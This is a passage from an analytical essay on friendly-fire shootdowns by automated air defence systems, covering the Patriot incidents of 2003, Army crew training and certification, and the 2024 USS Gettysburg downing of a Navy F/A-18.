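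StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the Patriot crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the system on automatic. If so, there was no human on the loop. But this is a single source, and its account may be garbled. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with the battery, recalled that everyone there thought they were under mortar attack when the American missile exploded.

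By then pilots had reason to worry about Patriot. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth on aircrews who took evasive action and called controllers to get a Patriot battery to break its lock. Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, was flying the F/A-18 that Patriot missiles shot down on 2 April. UPI (2003) reported that he had named the batteries among his main concerns in his last email home.

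### The F/A-18

White was one of two F/A-18 pilots returning past Karbala to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary of what followed. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its battalion's command centre, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and judged itself to be the target. Each report made the others seem more certain. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

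Hawley gives a different account of the launch. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any engagement, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April the officer directing the battle from the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only that the batteries prepare. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The officer either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure.

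The two accounts are closer than they seem. According to the investigation, as quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the command centre ordered the targeted battery "to launch status". This could be the same order Hawley reports, described without its unintended result.

They also differ on what the radars had detected. Central Command said that crews had mistaken White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley later wrote that electromagnetic interference had produced the track and that there was no object behind it. The interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, switched on its own radar seeker and found the F/A-18. If he is right, the crews never classified the aircraft, because they did not know it was there. The Defense Science Board was more cautious, writing that the data were often insufficient to determine exact causes.

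In both versions, the incident began with Patriot tracking a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to the press account in the database, Riggs had seen operators wondering whether the missiles on their screens were real. In this case, the agreement between two batteries reassured everyone. It probably should not have, because if the track was a ghost caused by interference between neighbouring batteries, the second battery did not provide independent confirmation.

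IFF could do little to expose this error, because a ballistic missile does not answer queries and a crew would therefore expect silence. Communications worked well enough that the mistake spread between the batteries and the command centre. The standby rule was an improvised safety measure that depended on everyone remembering what "ready" would do.

Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the command centre because he could have terminated the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and an example of hindsight bias. Central Command eventually said that no disciplinary action was warranted. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled the batteries' operations, barred them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. The batteries did not fire again during the invasion.

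### How far the interface was to blame

The Tornado case counts against the claim that such failures usually lie in the interface. The test proposed earlier was to ask where the correct information was, and the Patriot computer did not have it. The computer had no IFF reply and no data from other radars, and its rule was too broad, so it misidentified the aircraft, and the crew failed to catch the error. A better screen could have shown how little evidence supported the symbol, but no rearrangement of the battery's data would have revealed a Tornado. The clearest interface failure was on the aircraft, where a warning light did not come on for some power failures. Engineers looking only at Patriot's consoles would not have found it. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended changing the Tornado's IFF so that every kind of failure would trigger the warning.

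In the F/A-18 case, the false track was a fault in the sensors or software, but the launch may have been an interface failure. If Hawley's account is correct, the batteries' equipment was set to automatic, and the officer giving the order did not have that in mind. A person who has to remember the state of a machine in another vehicle will sometimes forget it. The Army's later remedy fits this reading. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new control, Weapon Safe, which required an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement and replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby. The interface matters much less, however, if the command centre deliberately ordered a launch, because the officer then got the result he intended.

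The Defense Science Board named displays among Patriot's shortfalls, along with the system's operating philosophy, protocols and software. The Board's public summary does not explain what was wrong with the displays, so it only weakly supports the claim about the interface. The other two shortfalls the Board identified were Mode 4, which "performed very poorly", and the lack of shared information between air defence systems.

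The case is much stronger evidence for including the operator in the test. Hawley writes that developers assumed operators would make up for known weaknesses in track classification, but nobody tested this assumption.

### Two engagements in eleven

US Patriot units fired on eleven occasions in the war, nine times at ballistic missiles and twice (18%) at friendly aircraft. The Army asked for Hawley's study because of that 18% figure, and people have cited it in discussions of Patriot ever since.

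Two mistakes in eleven engagements, or 18%, is a correct count but a poor estimate of Patriot's error rate in another war. If every engagement carries the same fixed chance of being a mistake, the 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from about 2% to 52%. At 2%, a series of eleven would include two or more mistakes roughly one time in 40, and at 52% it would include two or fewer about as rarely. One fewer mistake would have halved the figure to 9%.

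Even this wide range wrongly assumes that the engagements were independent. The crews had similar training and software. Commanders also changed the procedures after the first shootdown, and the change may have helped cause the second.

The rate also depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired ten times as many at defended areas and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been about 2% of engagements. A pilot would care more about the rate per sortie. Patriot shot down two aircraft in 41,000 coalition sorties, or one in every 20,500. The Defense Science Board counted every occasion on which one of about 60 Patriot units might have observed a friendly aircraft. It put these in the millions, which would make the failure rate something like one in a million.

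All these figures describe the same two shootdowns. Testers would almost certainly see no mistakes this rare in a few dozen ordinary flights past a battery, so they have to create the bad conditions on purpose, for example by sending an aircraft with its transponder off towards a battery with no data link.

### Vigilance and trust

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He thought Patriot operators had lacked vigilance, had not taken in what their screens showed, and had trusted the automation completely. Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry papers, interviewing people at Fort Bliss and watching crews train.

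Vane wanted to know how the air defence branch had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable, so the team did not reconstruct each operator's actions again. Hawley starts with what he calls undisciplined automation, meaning that Patriot's designers had automated functions with little attention to what was left for operators to do or whether anyone could reasonably do it. Operational tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified tracks, but the Army neither fully corrected this nor taught crews about it in training. Crews learned drills by rote, and the Army often put inexperienced people in the most important positions. The Army's board of inquiry said that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

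Hawley blamed the crews least because they had done what their training and commanders encouraged. His team recommended giving operators effective control over firing decisions and developing much more expert crews. A month later the Defense Science Board also called for more of a "man-in-the-loop" approach, in a passage Hawley quotes from its full report. The Army later changed some of its training and certification.

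Some of Vane's complaints fit the shootdowns better than others. Vigilance, meaning watching a quiet screen and noticing when something happens, does not seem to have failed. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado noticed the track, and the system checked IFF. On 2 April, people at two batteries and a command centre noticed a track and discussed it within seconds. Misplaced trust is a better explanation, particularly for the Tornado, where the crew's only evidence was the lack of a transponder reply and the computer's classification. An alert crew can still make this mistake, so more frequent breaks or a louder alarm would not have prevented it.

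The Tornado shootdown illustrates Hawley's claim that an inadequately trained crew leaves an automated system in effect fully automated. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, while the Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic. These accounts do not make clear whether someone at the battery approved the shot or merely did not stop it. The outcome for the aircrew would have been the same either way if the battery's crew were going to accept whatever label the computer gave.

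The claim is probably too strong as a description of every Patriot crew in Iraq, though. Riggs described operators who doubted the false missiles on their screens, and US units fired only eleven times in a month of fighting. At least some false tracks were not fired on. The crews may have held fire, the software may have dropped the tracks by itself, or, later, the launchers may have been on standby. To separate these explanations, investigators would need to know how many wrong recommendations the computers made and how many the crews refused, and nobody has published that count. The two shootdowns show that a crew could fail to add anything to the computer's judgement, but without the count we can't tell how often this happened.

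In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on Patriot's automatic mode, and he reports that a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. It counts in his favour that he made the argument before the accidents, but it also means that the Army's main human-factors account of them comes from someone who already had an explanation. He admits that researchers like him are good at foreseeing the kinds of errors people will make but very weak at foreseeing when they will happen or how many there will be.

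In *Patriot Wars* he accepts that people approving each shot could not keep up with a large missile attack, and that crews who trust the computer too little would also fail, so he is not simply arguing for less automation. The Defense Science Board likewise wrote that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic design. Patriot's designers had prepared for such attacks, but its crews in Iraq were operating among large numbers of friendly aircraft.

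### What earlier test reports had shown

After Hawley's team had reported, the Army official responsible for Patriot's requirements asked how the Army could have studied the human side of Patriot for over 20 years and missed what the team had found. Those studies were part of Manpower and Personnel Integration (MANPRINT), a programme the Army set up in the mid-1980s to consider soldiers during the design of equipment. Hawley's team went back through the available MANPRINT assessments and Patriot test reports.

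They found that many of the problems of 2003 had already begun to appear in earlier test results. Assessors had usually dismissed them as isolated training problems that units or schools could fix later, but most were never fixed. Other warnings came from outside MANPRINT. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises and was puzzled that the problem had never received enough support to be fixed properly.

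The assessments had changed little since the 1980s. They dealt with controls, symbols and display layout, and relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews with experienced users. These methods suited a missile system that people operated mostly by hand. As Patriot became more automated, its operators became supervisors, but the assessors kept asking the same questions. Soldiers can more easily report that a button is hard to reach than that they trust the computer too much, especially if they have never seen it make a serious mistake.

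The Patriot case complicates the claim about interfaces. The Army had studied Patriot's interface in the narrow sense of screens and switches for two decades, but had missed the larger problem of whether a crew could supervise the machine at all. Hawley found that the Patriot assessments mentioned neither the Vincennes shootdown nor the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, although specialists in his field had discussed both at length.

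The review shows only that the documents contain no discussion of the problems of supervision and training, and he is careful not to claim that assessors never noticed them. As a member of the community he was criticising, he had an interest in the result, but he is fairly hard on that community and writes that the official's implied criticism was justified.

The way the Army divided the work was part of the explanation. MANPRINT had separate specialists for subjects such as training, personnel, equipment design and safety, but none of them covered how automation changed what crews needed to know. The Army also classified soldier performance under "supportability" rather than system performance, so testers treated it as secondary. If a crew fired at the wrong track, an assessor could record a training problem without concluding that the weapon had failed.

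This habit continued after the shootdowns. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software meant to fix deficiencies exposed in Iraq, and Hawley's team evaluated the human side. In the tests, friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections, were still far too frequent. The team came under heavy pressure to support releasing the software on the promise of later fixes. According to Hawley, the request for release mostly ignored the human performance problems.

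The Army's rules made this easier. If a test revealed an equipment fault, the programme manager had to produce a plan to correct it, and an independent evaluator monitored the work. If a test revealed that crews lacked necessary training, the evaluator could tell the responsible commands, but he judged that he had no authority to demand a plan from them.

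## How Patriot crews are trained and certified

The Army's board of inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns criticised the "limited standard" of Patriot crews. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) identifies this standard as the Table VIII exam, the eighth of twelve stages in Patriot's gunnery programme and the entry-level standard for crews.

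A table in this sense is a group of tasks that soldiers master before moving on to the next. *Missile Defense Certification* (Biggs, 2008) describes the programme as the Army's 2004 manual set it out, and reprints an example score sheet. Biggs, who was comparing Patriot with Aegis, was a Navy lieutenant, which may have influenced his preference for the Navy's methods. The Army was still using the tables when Pulliam (2021), in *1/1 ADA soldiers conduct Gunnery Table VII evaluations*, reported on a battery taking Table VII on Okinawa, although the points and deadlines may have changed since 2004.

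### From single tasks to an air battle

The deadlines below run from the day a soldier joins the unit. The 270-day limit and the difficulty levels come from one battalion's version of the programme, which Hawley and Mares describe.

| Tables | What soldiers do | Hardest scenario, on a scale of 17 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| I–IV, basic | Individuals learn their own jobs and take written and practical exams | 5 | 90 days |
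| V–VIII, intermediate | Crews move the battery, set it up and fight by day | 11 | 180 days |
| IX–XII, advanced | Crews do the same at night against heavier attacks | 16 | 270 days |

Soldiers were supposed to arrive from Army schools at the level of Table IV, but trainers in the units told Hawley and Mares that new soldiers were generally below that level.

From Table V onwards the Army trains crews. Three people fight the air battle from the engagement control station, a shelter on the back of a truck. A tactical control officer identifies tracks and assigns targets, an assistant carries out the engagements, and a third soldier handles communications. For Table VIII the whole battery packs up its radar, launchers and generators, drives to a new site, sets them up and fights a simulated battle. The battle lasts 45 to 60 minutes and includes aircraft, ballistic missiles and equipment failures.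 DVIDS (2015), a US military news service, reported that one battalion at Fort Hood spent several weeks living and working in the field before it finished.

The brigade is responsible for these evaluations and usually borrows evaluators from another of its battalions when it can. These evaluators do not work for the crew's own commander, but the brigade also needs batteries that can deploy, so it has a reason to be lenient. Hawley and Mares warned commanders against "rubber rulers". Army specialists called master gunners are meant to prevent such leniency. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Master Gunner Course Held in Japan for the First Time* quotes a senior sergeant telling students in 2021 that they must know the standard and enforce it.

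### What a crew has to score

On the example score sheet for the air battle, a crew starts with 200 points and needs 140 to pass. The evaluator takes off 3 points for a step done wrong and 6 for a step missed. The deduction for engaging a friendly aircraft is 61 points, one more than a crew can lose and still pass, so a single such mistake fails a crew that did everything else perfectly. The deduction for each enemy aircraft or missile that gets through to a defended site is 30 points, so a crew that lets two through and makes no other mistake passes with exactly 140.

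The sheet therefore counts both wrongful engagements and missed attackers, as a test of joint performance should. Some of the weights are odd. A crew that activates an airspace zone more than 30 seconds late loses 30 points, the same as for letting a missile hit the airfield. The penalty makes some sense because pilots depend on those zones, but it also rewards a crew for operating its switches on time.

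The 61-point penalty applies only if the crew engaged the friendly aircraft "due to a crew error". In the Tornado case, the computer mislabelled the jet, and the British inquiry found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. One evaluator might decide that such a crew had made no error and deduct nothing. Another might deduct 6 points for a missed step, because the same sheet requires the officer to verify the identity of every target, and pass the crew with 194. A stricter evaluator would treat the missed check as the crew error and fail them. Evaluators must make this decision themselves, although it is the most important one on the sheet for a weapon with a person in the loop.

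Evaluators also question the crew. Their checklist includes several subjects that mattered in 2003, such as identifying anti-radiation missiles, using IFF Modes 1 and 4, and responding to a communications failure. A crew that can explain all of these may still not notice when one of these situations arises.

### How a certificate lapses

Crews renew Table VIII every 180 days until they reach the advanced level, and Table XII every year. A battery must also keep a minimum number of certified crews, including two for the control station and five for the launchers. It loses its certification if it falls below the minimum or if an equipment crew fails an evaluation. A battery with exactly two control station crews can therefore lose its certification if a transfer breaks up one of them.

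Biggs does not list new software as grounds for decertification. The Army trains units on major updates, but he mentions no rule requiring crews to recertify afterwards.

The certificate also hides differences between crews. Biggs points out that two units with the same certificate are reported as equally ready, even if one has a maintainer with four years' experience and the other has a beginner. The evaluators' sheets would show some of these differences, but in 2008 the Army recorded them by hand and had no common database for the results. It could not easily find out how often its crews shot at friendly aircraft in simulators or which kinds of scenario caused the most mistakes, information that testers of the next software version could have used.

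### Routine and adaptive expertise

A crew has routine expertise if it performs its drills quickly and reliably when things are what they appear to be. It has adaptive expertise if it can also recognise when a situation does not fit the drill and work out what to do instead. Hawley and Mares write that Table VIII produces routine expertise, and that people they interviewed often called it a "learners permit".

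In 2015, a Patriot battalion's master evaluator at Fort Hood told DVIDS that a unit with Table VIII was "trained and ready to assume a real world mission" anywhere. He may well have been right about moving the battery, setting it up and shooting at missiles, but Hawley and Mares were worried about battles in which the screen shows the crew wrong information.

Experienced people make quick decisions by matching what they see to a pattern they know and doing what worked before. A crew can therefore pass every rehearsed scenario and still fail in an unfamiliar one. If every silent, fast, descending track in training was an enemy, the crew knows no other pattern for such a track. The Tornado would have looked familiar to such a crew, so they would have seen no reason to stop and think.

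Hawley and Mares estimate that a training scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because the trainees recognise it and start playing to win. In feedback, telling a crew that it made the wrong choice is less useful than explaining which evidence it should have noticed.

Two hypothetical 50-minute scenarios, each with the same four ballistic missiles and two enemy aircraft, could distinguish the two kinds of expertise. A well-drilled crew would pass the first, in which the data link works, the computer labels everything correctly, and a returning friendly jet answers the IFF query.

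In the second, the data link fails after 20 minutes. Ten minutes later, a friendly jet with a dead transponder descends towards the airfield, and the computer labels it an anti-radiation missile. The crew has one minute to respond and a working voice radio to a neighbouring battery, which knows about the jet. A crew with only routine expertise sends the IFF query, gets no reply and fires, as it has learned to do. An adaptive crew realises that it has very little evidence for the label without the link, so it radios the neighbouring battery to check.

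In half of the runs, the tester should replace the jet with a real missile and have the neighbouring battery answer that no friendly aircraft is there. Otherwise a crew could pass by refusing to fire at anything with that label. Varying how much time the crew has would also be useful. If even the best crews fail when they have ten seconds, the problem is in the weapon's design and more training will not solve it.

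The second scenario would also soon stop surprising crews. The Defense Science Board wanted training with "unbriefed surprises", but Hawley and Mares warn that adding the events of 2003 to the exercises isn't enough. A crew that has practised the Tornado case several times has learned it as another drill, so the next surprise has to be something else, such as a missile that two batteries report but that does not exist.

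Much of the evidence for this kind of training comes from other fields. Hawley and Mares cite research on Army helicopter and aeroplane crews, in which teaching people to coordinate improved their performance about as much as keeping the same crew together. For Patriot, they rely mainly on interviews, observations of crew training, and the shootdowns. This evidence makes the distinction plausible, but a commander could not use it to estimate how many mistakes adaptive training would prevent.

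### How long expertise takes

Hawley and Mares use the psychologist Donald Norman's rule of thumb that entry-level expertise in a complex activity takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work. A soldier who reaches Table XII after 270 days has worked roughly 1,500 hours in the unit, many of them on other duties.

They also report that an Israeli Patriot officer needed at least 31 months of training and unit experience for full certification as a tactical control officer, and that US air traffic controllers who handle aircraft between airports needed 28 to 40 months. These figures include initial training, while the American figure of 270 days starts when a soldier joins the unit, so the gap is smaller than it looks. American operators also keep learning after Table XII. But the Israeli air force and the US aviation authority made people wait much longer before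 giving them full responsibility, and that seems a better argument than the 5,000 hours, a round number for any difficult skill.

Better equipment could save some training time. In 2022 soldiers tested a Patriot upgrade with a simpler interface, and a sergeant quoted in the U.S. Army's *Air Defenders test newest Patriot Missile upgrades* said that newcomers would need to know key words instead of memorising a full database. The claim is plausible, though it is one soldier's opinion in an Army news story. The Army could use the saved hours to train soldiers on confusing scenarios, or it could certify them sooner.

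### What the Army changed after 2003

The research that General Vane requested in 2004 continued for two more years. In the second year, the Army official responsible for Patriot's requirements asked the team for more detailed guidance. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006), one of the resulting reports, named three obstacles to developing adaptive crews: the time allowed for training and the way soldiers moved between jobs; the quality of the training; and soldiers' motivation to become air defence professionals.

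In the third year, the researchers were supposed to help the Army put some of this into practice. They also watched a unit prepare for the 2006 software test. From autumn 2005 to summer 2006, the unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not reach their performance objectives. Hawley and Mares write that many of the problems they had already described were recurring. Poor training can also make the test results misleading, because a crew that has not learned the new software can make it look worse than it is, or make mistakes that hide a real fault.

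They responded with a practical guide for battalion commanders, modelled on the battalion programme in the table above, which they thought had an excellent structure. They wanted commanders to continue serious training after Table XII, teach teamwork the way airlines do, and judge crews on the whole job as well as on separate tasks.

The Army adopted some reforms, including the Weapon Safe control and an advanced course for Patriot officers created in response to the war. Fort Sill's *ADA Patriot Top Gun Course* describes "graduate level" training in designing a defence and managing a battle. Students who score below 90% on a re-test are sent home. Graduates are expected to teach others when they return, so most crews benefit only indirectly.

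It did not change the certification a unit needed to deploy, which was still Table VIII in 2015. The U.S. Army's *Train as you Fight* describes a battery that became the first in the Pacific to complete a collective Table XII certification with Patriot. Earlier batteries had been defending bases there without it. They may not have broken any rule, because the 2004 manual required crews to pass Table XII every year, and that requirement did not necessarily apply to a whole battery.

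Crews also still needed to be able to doubt what their screens showed. According to DOT&E's *Patriot Advanced Capability (PAC)-3*, the latest Patriot software in fiscal year 2018 was still intended partly to improve identification and reduce false tracks.

It is hard to say whether crews improved. The first large test after the shootdowns went badly, and counting certificates would not show improvement, because crews also had certificates in 2003. It would be more useful to compare how similar crews handled similar surprises before and after the reforms.

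### The Navy's way with Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compared Patriot and Aegis for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The two systems have very similar modes, so the researchers looked for differences in how each service uses automation, including its doctrine, training and certification.

Biggs's account of how the Navy certified ships for ballistic missile defence gives some support for this. A separate training organisation and someone from the staff of the captain's superior assessed each ship. They examined the ship's training team as well as its operators, because the Navy wanted each ship to be able to train its own crew. The ship also needed a plan for replacing members of its watch teams over the coming year, and battle orders signed by the current captain. These requirements dealt with turnover more directly than the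 Army's minimum number of crews did. The assessors put the results into a database that commanders could use to compare ships.

The two systems still had much in common. Biggs counted 239 items on a typical Navy data sheet, only 17 of them numerical. A ship could deploy with its basic certificate and without the advanced exercises that normally followed, just as a battery could deploy with Table VIII. New software was a weak point for the Navy too. Its assessors checked what share of newly installed equipment and software had passed installation tests, but that check did not show whether the crew understood them.

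Kahn and colleagues published their comparison before the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter in December 2024. The accident shows that the Navy's methods do not always prevent such mistakes, and Vincennes, which sailed with top readiness ratings, was already a reason to doubt that they did. The narrower claim that two services can use similar automation very differently still holds. One accident does not show that Aegis crews are as likely as Patriot crews to shoot down a friendly aircraft.

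Accident records are a poor way to rank the two services, because a crew that seldom has to fire among friendly aircraft will have a clean record whether or not its training is good. Patriot crews also work in small teams, often with a junior officer in charge, while on Vincennes the captain turned the key. To find out how much the training contributes, the Pentagon would have to give Army and Navy crews equivalent surprises in a simulator, with the same information and the same time to decide.

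## USS Gettysburg and the Navy jets it fired on, 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg had completed the Navy's required training and received its certificate before it sailed in September 2024 with the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. Three months later, in the Red Sea, its crew fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier. The first missile destroyed a jet, whose two aviators ejected and survived. The second missed another jet by one or two aircraft lengths. The crew also tracked a third friendly aircraft as a threat but did not fire at it.

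Gettysburg carried Aegis, as USS Vincennes had in 1988. This time the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft was unreliable, and the people using it that night did not know it was unreliable.

Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who commanded a different carrier strike group, oversaw the Navy's investigation. The Navy released a redacted version of the 152-page report on 4 December 2025, along with a short summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025). Most of the public detail comes from passages that journalists and other officers have since quoted.

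### The night of 21–22 December

Times are GMT, three hours behind local time. The carrier Truman reached the Red Sea on 14 December, and Gettysburg followed on the 18th. On the evening of the 21st, Truman launched the group's first strike on Houthi forces in Yemen. The Houthis fired back sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected, and the group's commanders kept some of the returning jets in the air to help defend the ships. Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this change surprised him and that he had called his superiors about it, according to Air Force Times. A US official told TWZ that the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*).

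In *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, Shukla (2026), an Indian Air Force officer, reconstructs the timing from the redacted report and writes that the last strike aircraft landed at 21:51. Two fighter patrols, some tankers and an E-2D radar plane were still flying, but people on Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. That belief may have started because all the strike aircraft had landed.

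At 23:23 the cruiser detected two incoming tracks. The first was a Super Hornet that had been refuelling other jets. It was passing 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The second was five nautical miles behind it, at 5,000 feet. Gettysburg's crew labelled both "unknown" and then took them for cruise missiles. At 23:24 the crew announced by radio that they were engaging, and they fired. They fired again about 40 seconds later.

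The aviators in the first jet saw the launch and assumed the cruiser was shooting at a drone. They ejected after the missile turned towards them. The second crew used their afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle until the missile's motor burned out.

The weapon had a human in the loop throughout. Shukla lists three people who took part in the decision: the officer in charge of anti-air warfare, the tactical action officer and the captain.

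### How the ship lost its own aircraft

The crew should have had several ways to recognise these jets. One was Link 16, a data link that ships and aircraft share, over which aircraft regularly broadcast their position and identity. Investigators found that the link's performance on Gettysburg had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks, and that on the night of the shooting it failed from about 18:15 until just after 21:00. That outage ended more than two hours before the shooting, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

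Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, offers another explanation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote before the Navy released its report and relied on unnamed sources. According to Eyer, position and identity messages sometimes got stuck in the ship's computers and never reached an operator. He also writes that the jet was reportedly not transmitting on Link 16 at the time, which would put the fault on the aircraft. The investigation lists a problem with the position and identity messages among the cruiser's deficiencies, which fits his first explanation better.

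The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system performed worse. It sends an encrypted query, called Mode 5, that only friendly aircraft can decode and answer. In the week before the shooting, the watch officer's logbook recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 faults a day. In the five hours before the shooting, the system failed and sailors reset it five times.

The passages quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describe these faults. The screen sometimes showed stale IFF data or no Mode 5 replies, and some tracks spiralled. The system also failed to match IFF replies with tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into one shared picture. Without that match, an operator can see a friendly reply and a track on the same screen with nothing to show that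 they belong to the same aircraft. On Vincennes, by contrast, an operator had attached a reply to the wrong aircraft.

Eyer goes further, saying that CEC was not working on Gettysburg at all that night and that the ship had not reported this. The E-2D had set up the network at 17:11 but was having trouble with its own radar.

Gettysburg's crew had to reduce the coverage of the ship's main radar until shortly before the engagements because its Seahawk helicopter was coming in to land. Eyer explains that a cruiser shuts down much of this radar during helicopter operations to avoid harming the aircraft. He also says that at least one operator had received a positive Mode 5 reply from the jet before the crew reduced the coverage. When the radar picked the jet up again, somebody identified it as an incoming missile.

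If he is right, the ship had identified the aircraft correctly but lost that identification when it lost the track. Because a new track has no history, a tanker that had been flying near the ships for some time would have appeared suddenly, low, close and heading for the carrier, much as a cruise missile might.

Aegis had one last safeguard. Eyer writes that it automatically sends a Mode 5 query before a launch and will not fire at an aircraft that answers. But this check depended on the same IFF equipment. The operators, the captain and the automatic lock all relied on the same reply, so a single fault could defeat all three.

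### Why a blank screen would have been safer

The watchstanders did not know that their IFF was failing, TWZ reports. Investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. A blank screen would at least have shown them that they had no IFF information.

Suppose a ship detects 900 friendly aircraft and 100 missiles approaching. Missiles never answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. If the IFF system works well, 1% of friendly aircraft also fail to answer, perhaps because of a broken transponder. The crew then sees 109 silent tracks, of which 9, or about 8%, are friendly, so the crew can reasonably treat a silent track as a probable missile.

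If a fault on the ship loses half of the replies, the crew sees 550 silent tracks, of which 450 (82%) are friendly. A crew that trusts its screen still believes the figure is 8%.

The strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(no reply | missile) / P(no reply | friendly aircraft).

With working IFF the ratio is 1 / 0.01, so silence multiplies the odds of a missile by 100. With the fault it is 1 / 0.5, so silence only doubles the odds. With a blank screen the ratio is 1, and the crew knows only what it knew before, that nine tracks in ten are friendly. It then has an obvious reason to ask the carrier what it has on approach.

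A blank screen also carries a risk, since a crew that stops to make radio calls may let a real missile through. Software cannot always detect this kind of failure, because a lost reply looks the same as no reply. But it could keep checking the IFF against friendly aircraft whose positions the crew already knows, and display a warning when those aircraft stop answering. The warning would have to stay up until the fault was gone, because sailors soon ignore an alarm that comes and goes eleven times a day.

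Faults that come and go are also easy to leave unreported. Shukla quotes a Navy manual that defines an equipment casualty as, roughly, a malfunction that the crew cannot correct within 48 hours. A fault that disappears after a reset does not fit that definition, however often it returns. This may be part of the reason the strike group's staff did not know about Gettysburg's IFF trouble. It hardly excuses the failure to report the trouble, which Shukla calls a direct violation of the group's standing orders. Under those orders, every US ship should have had fully working IFF.

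A logbook recorded that the IFF was unreliable, but the people who needed to know were looking at a screen that didn't show it. By the rule applied to the earlier accidents, that is an interface failure in the broad sense. The Mode 5 replies are harder to classify. If they reached the ship and got stuck in a computer, a programmer could fix the problem without changing the display. But a tester who examined only the display would have found no fault, and one who examined only the radio receiver might not have either.

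### Seven days in forty-five

Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting. Over the first three months of the deployment, the ship was with the group on only 23% of the days when the carrier flew aircraft. Air Force Times reports that the cruiser and the carrier spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart. These figures cover different periods and count different things, but they all suggest that the group had little practice together.

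The command arrangements made this separation more dangerous. Hodges, the group's air and missile defence commander, was responsible for shooting down threats with missiles, while another officer, on Truman, controlled the fighters. Each had to know what the other was doing to keep the missiles away from the fighters.

Gettysburg's crew and Truman's aviators had not planned the night together. The aviators could not remember anyone from the air and missile defence commander's team attending the rehearsal for the strike. According to Shukla, Gettysburg's crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing. The slides left out the plan for the defending fighters, the zones where fighters and missiles could both attack, and the ranges at which one would hand over to the other. Air Force Times reports that the commander had not fully approved the air wing's defence briefing, and that it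 did not go to every unit involved.

Better slides would have helped only partly, because the plan changed when the Houthis fired back. The crew would still have had to find out which jets were staying in the air. But knowing the original plan would have given them something to update, and might have made them slower to assume that no friendly aircraft were airborne.

Fatigue may also have contributed, as the group had been fighting off missiles and drones for several hours. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes a finding that "physiological and psychological factors" may have made it harder for the sailors to understand what was happening. A Business Insider article reposted by Ubirata Online also mentions possible fatigue. Neither account says how long anyone had been awake, so the size of any effect is unknown.

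### Forty seconds and five minutes

In the Navy, "forceful backup" is the duty to speak up when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake, and to keep speaking up until someone responds. Investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting but did not provide this backup.

Eyer describes two failed attempts to pass on the jet's identity. An operator on Gettysburg identified the jet from its radar emissions, but apparently reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier said over the air defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but she did not persist. A sailor who has pressed the correct button has some reason to think the report has arrived, though investigators could fairly say that both people should have been more insistent. A crew that knew its computers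 were losing messages would have known to make such reports aloud.

The admiral's staff on Truman oversaw the captain. The strike group used "command by negation", in which a subordinate announces what he is about to do and does it unless a superior objects. The captain was therefore in the loop, but the staff were only on the loop, because he could proceed if they said nothing.

According to Task & Purpose, investigators thought that the admiral should have stopped the second shot. The launches were about 40 seconds apart, so he could have done so only if he or his staff had doubted the first one almost immediately. The inaction over the next few minutes is harder to defend. At 23:25 the group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the ships' crews had been treating as a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who monitored the fight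 for the admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

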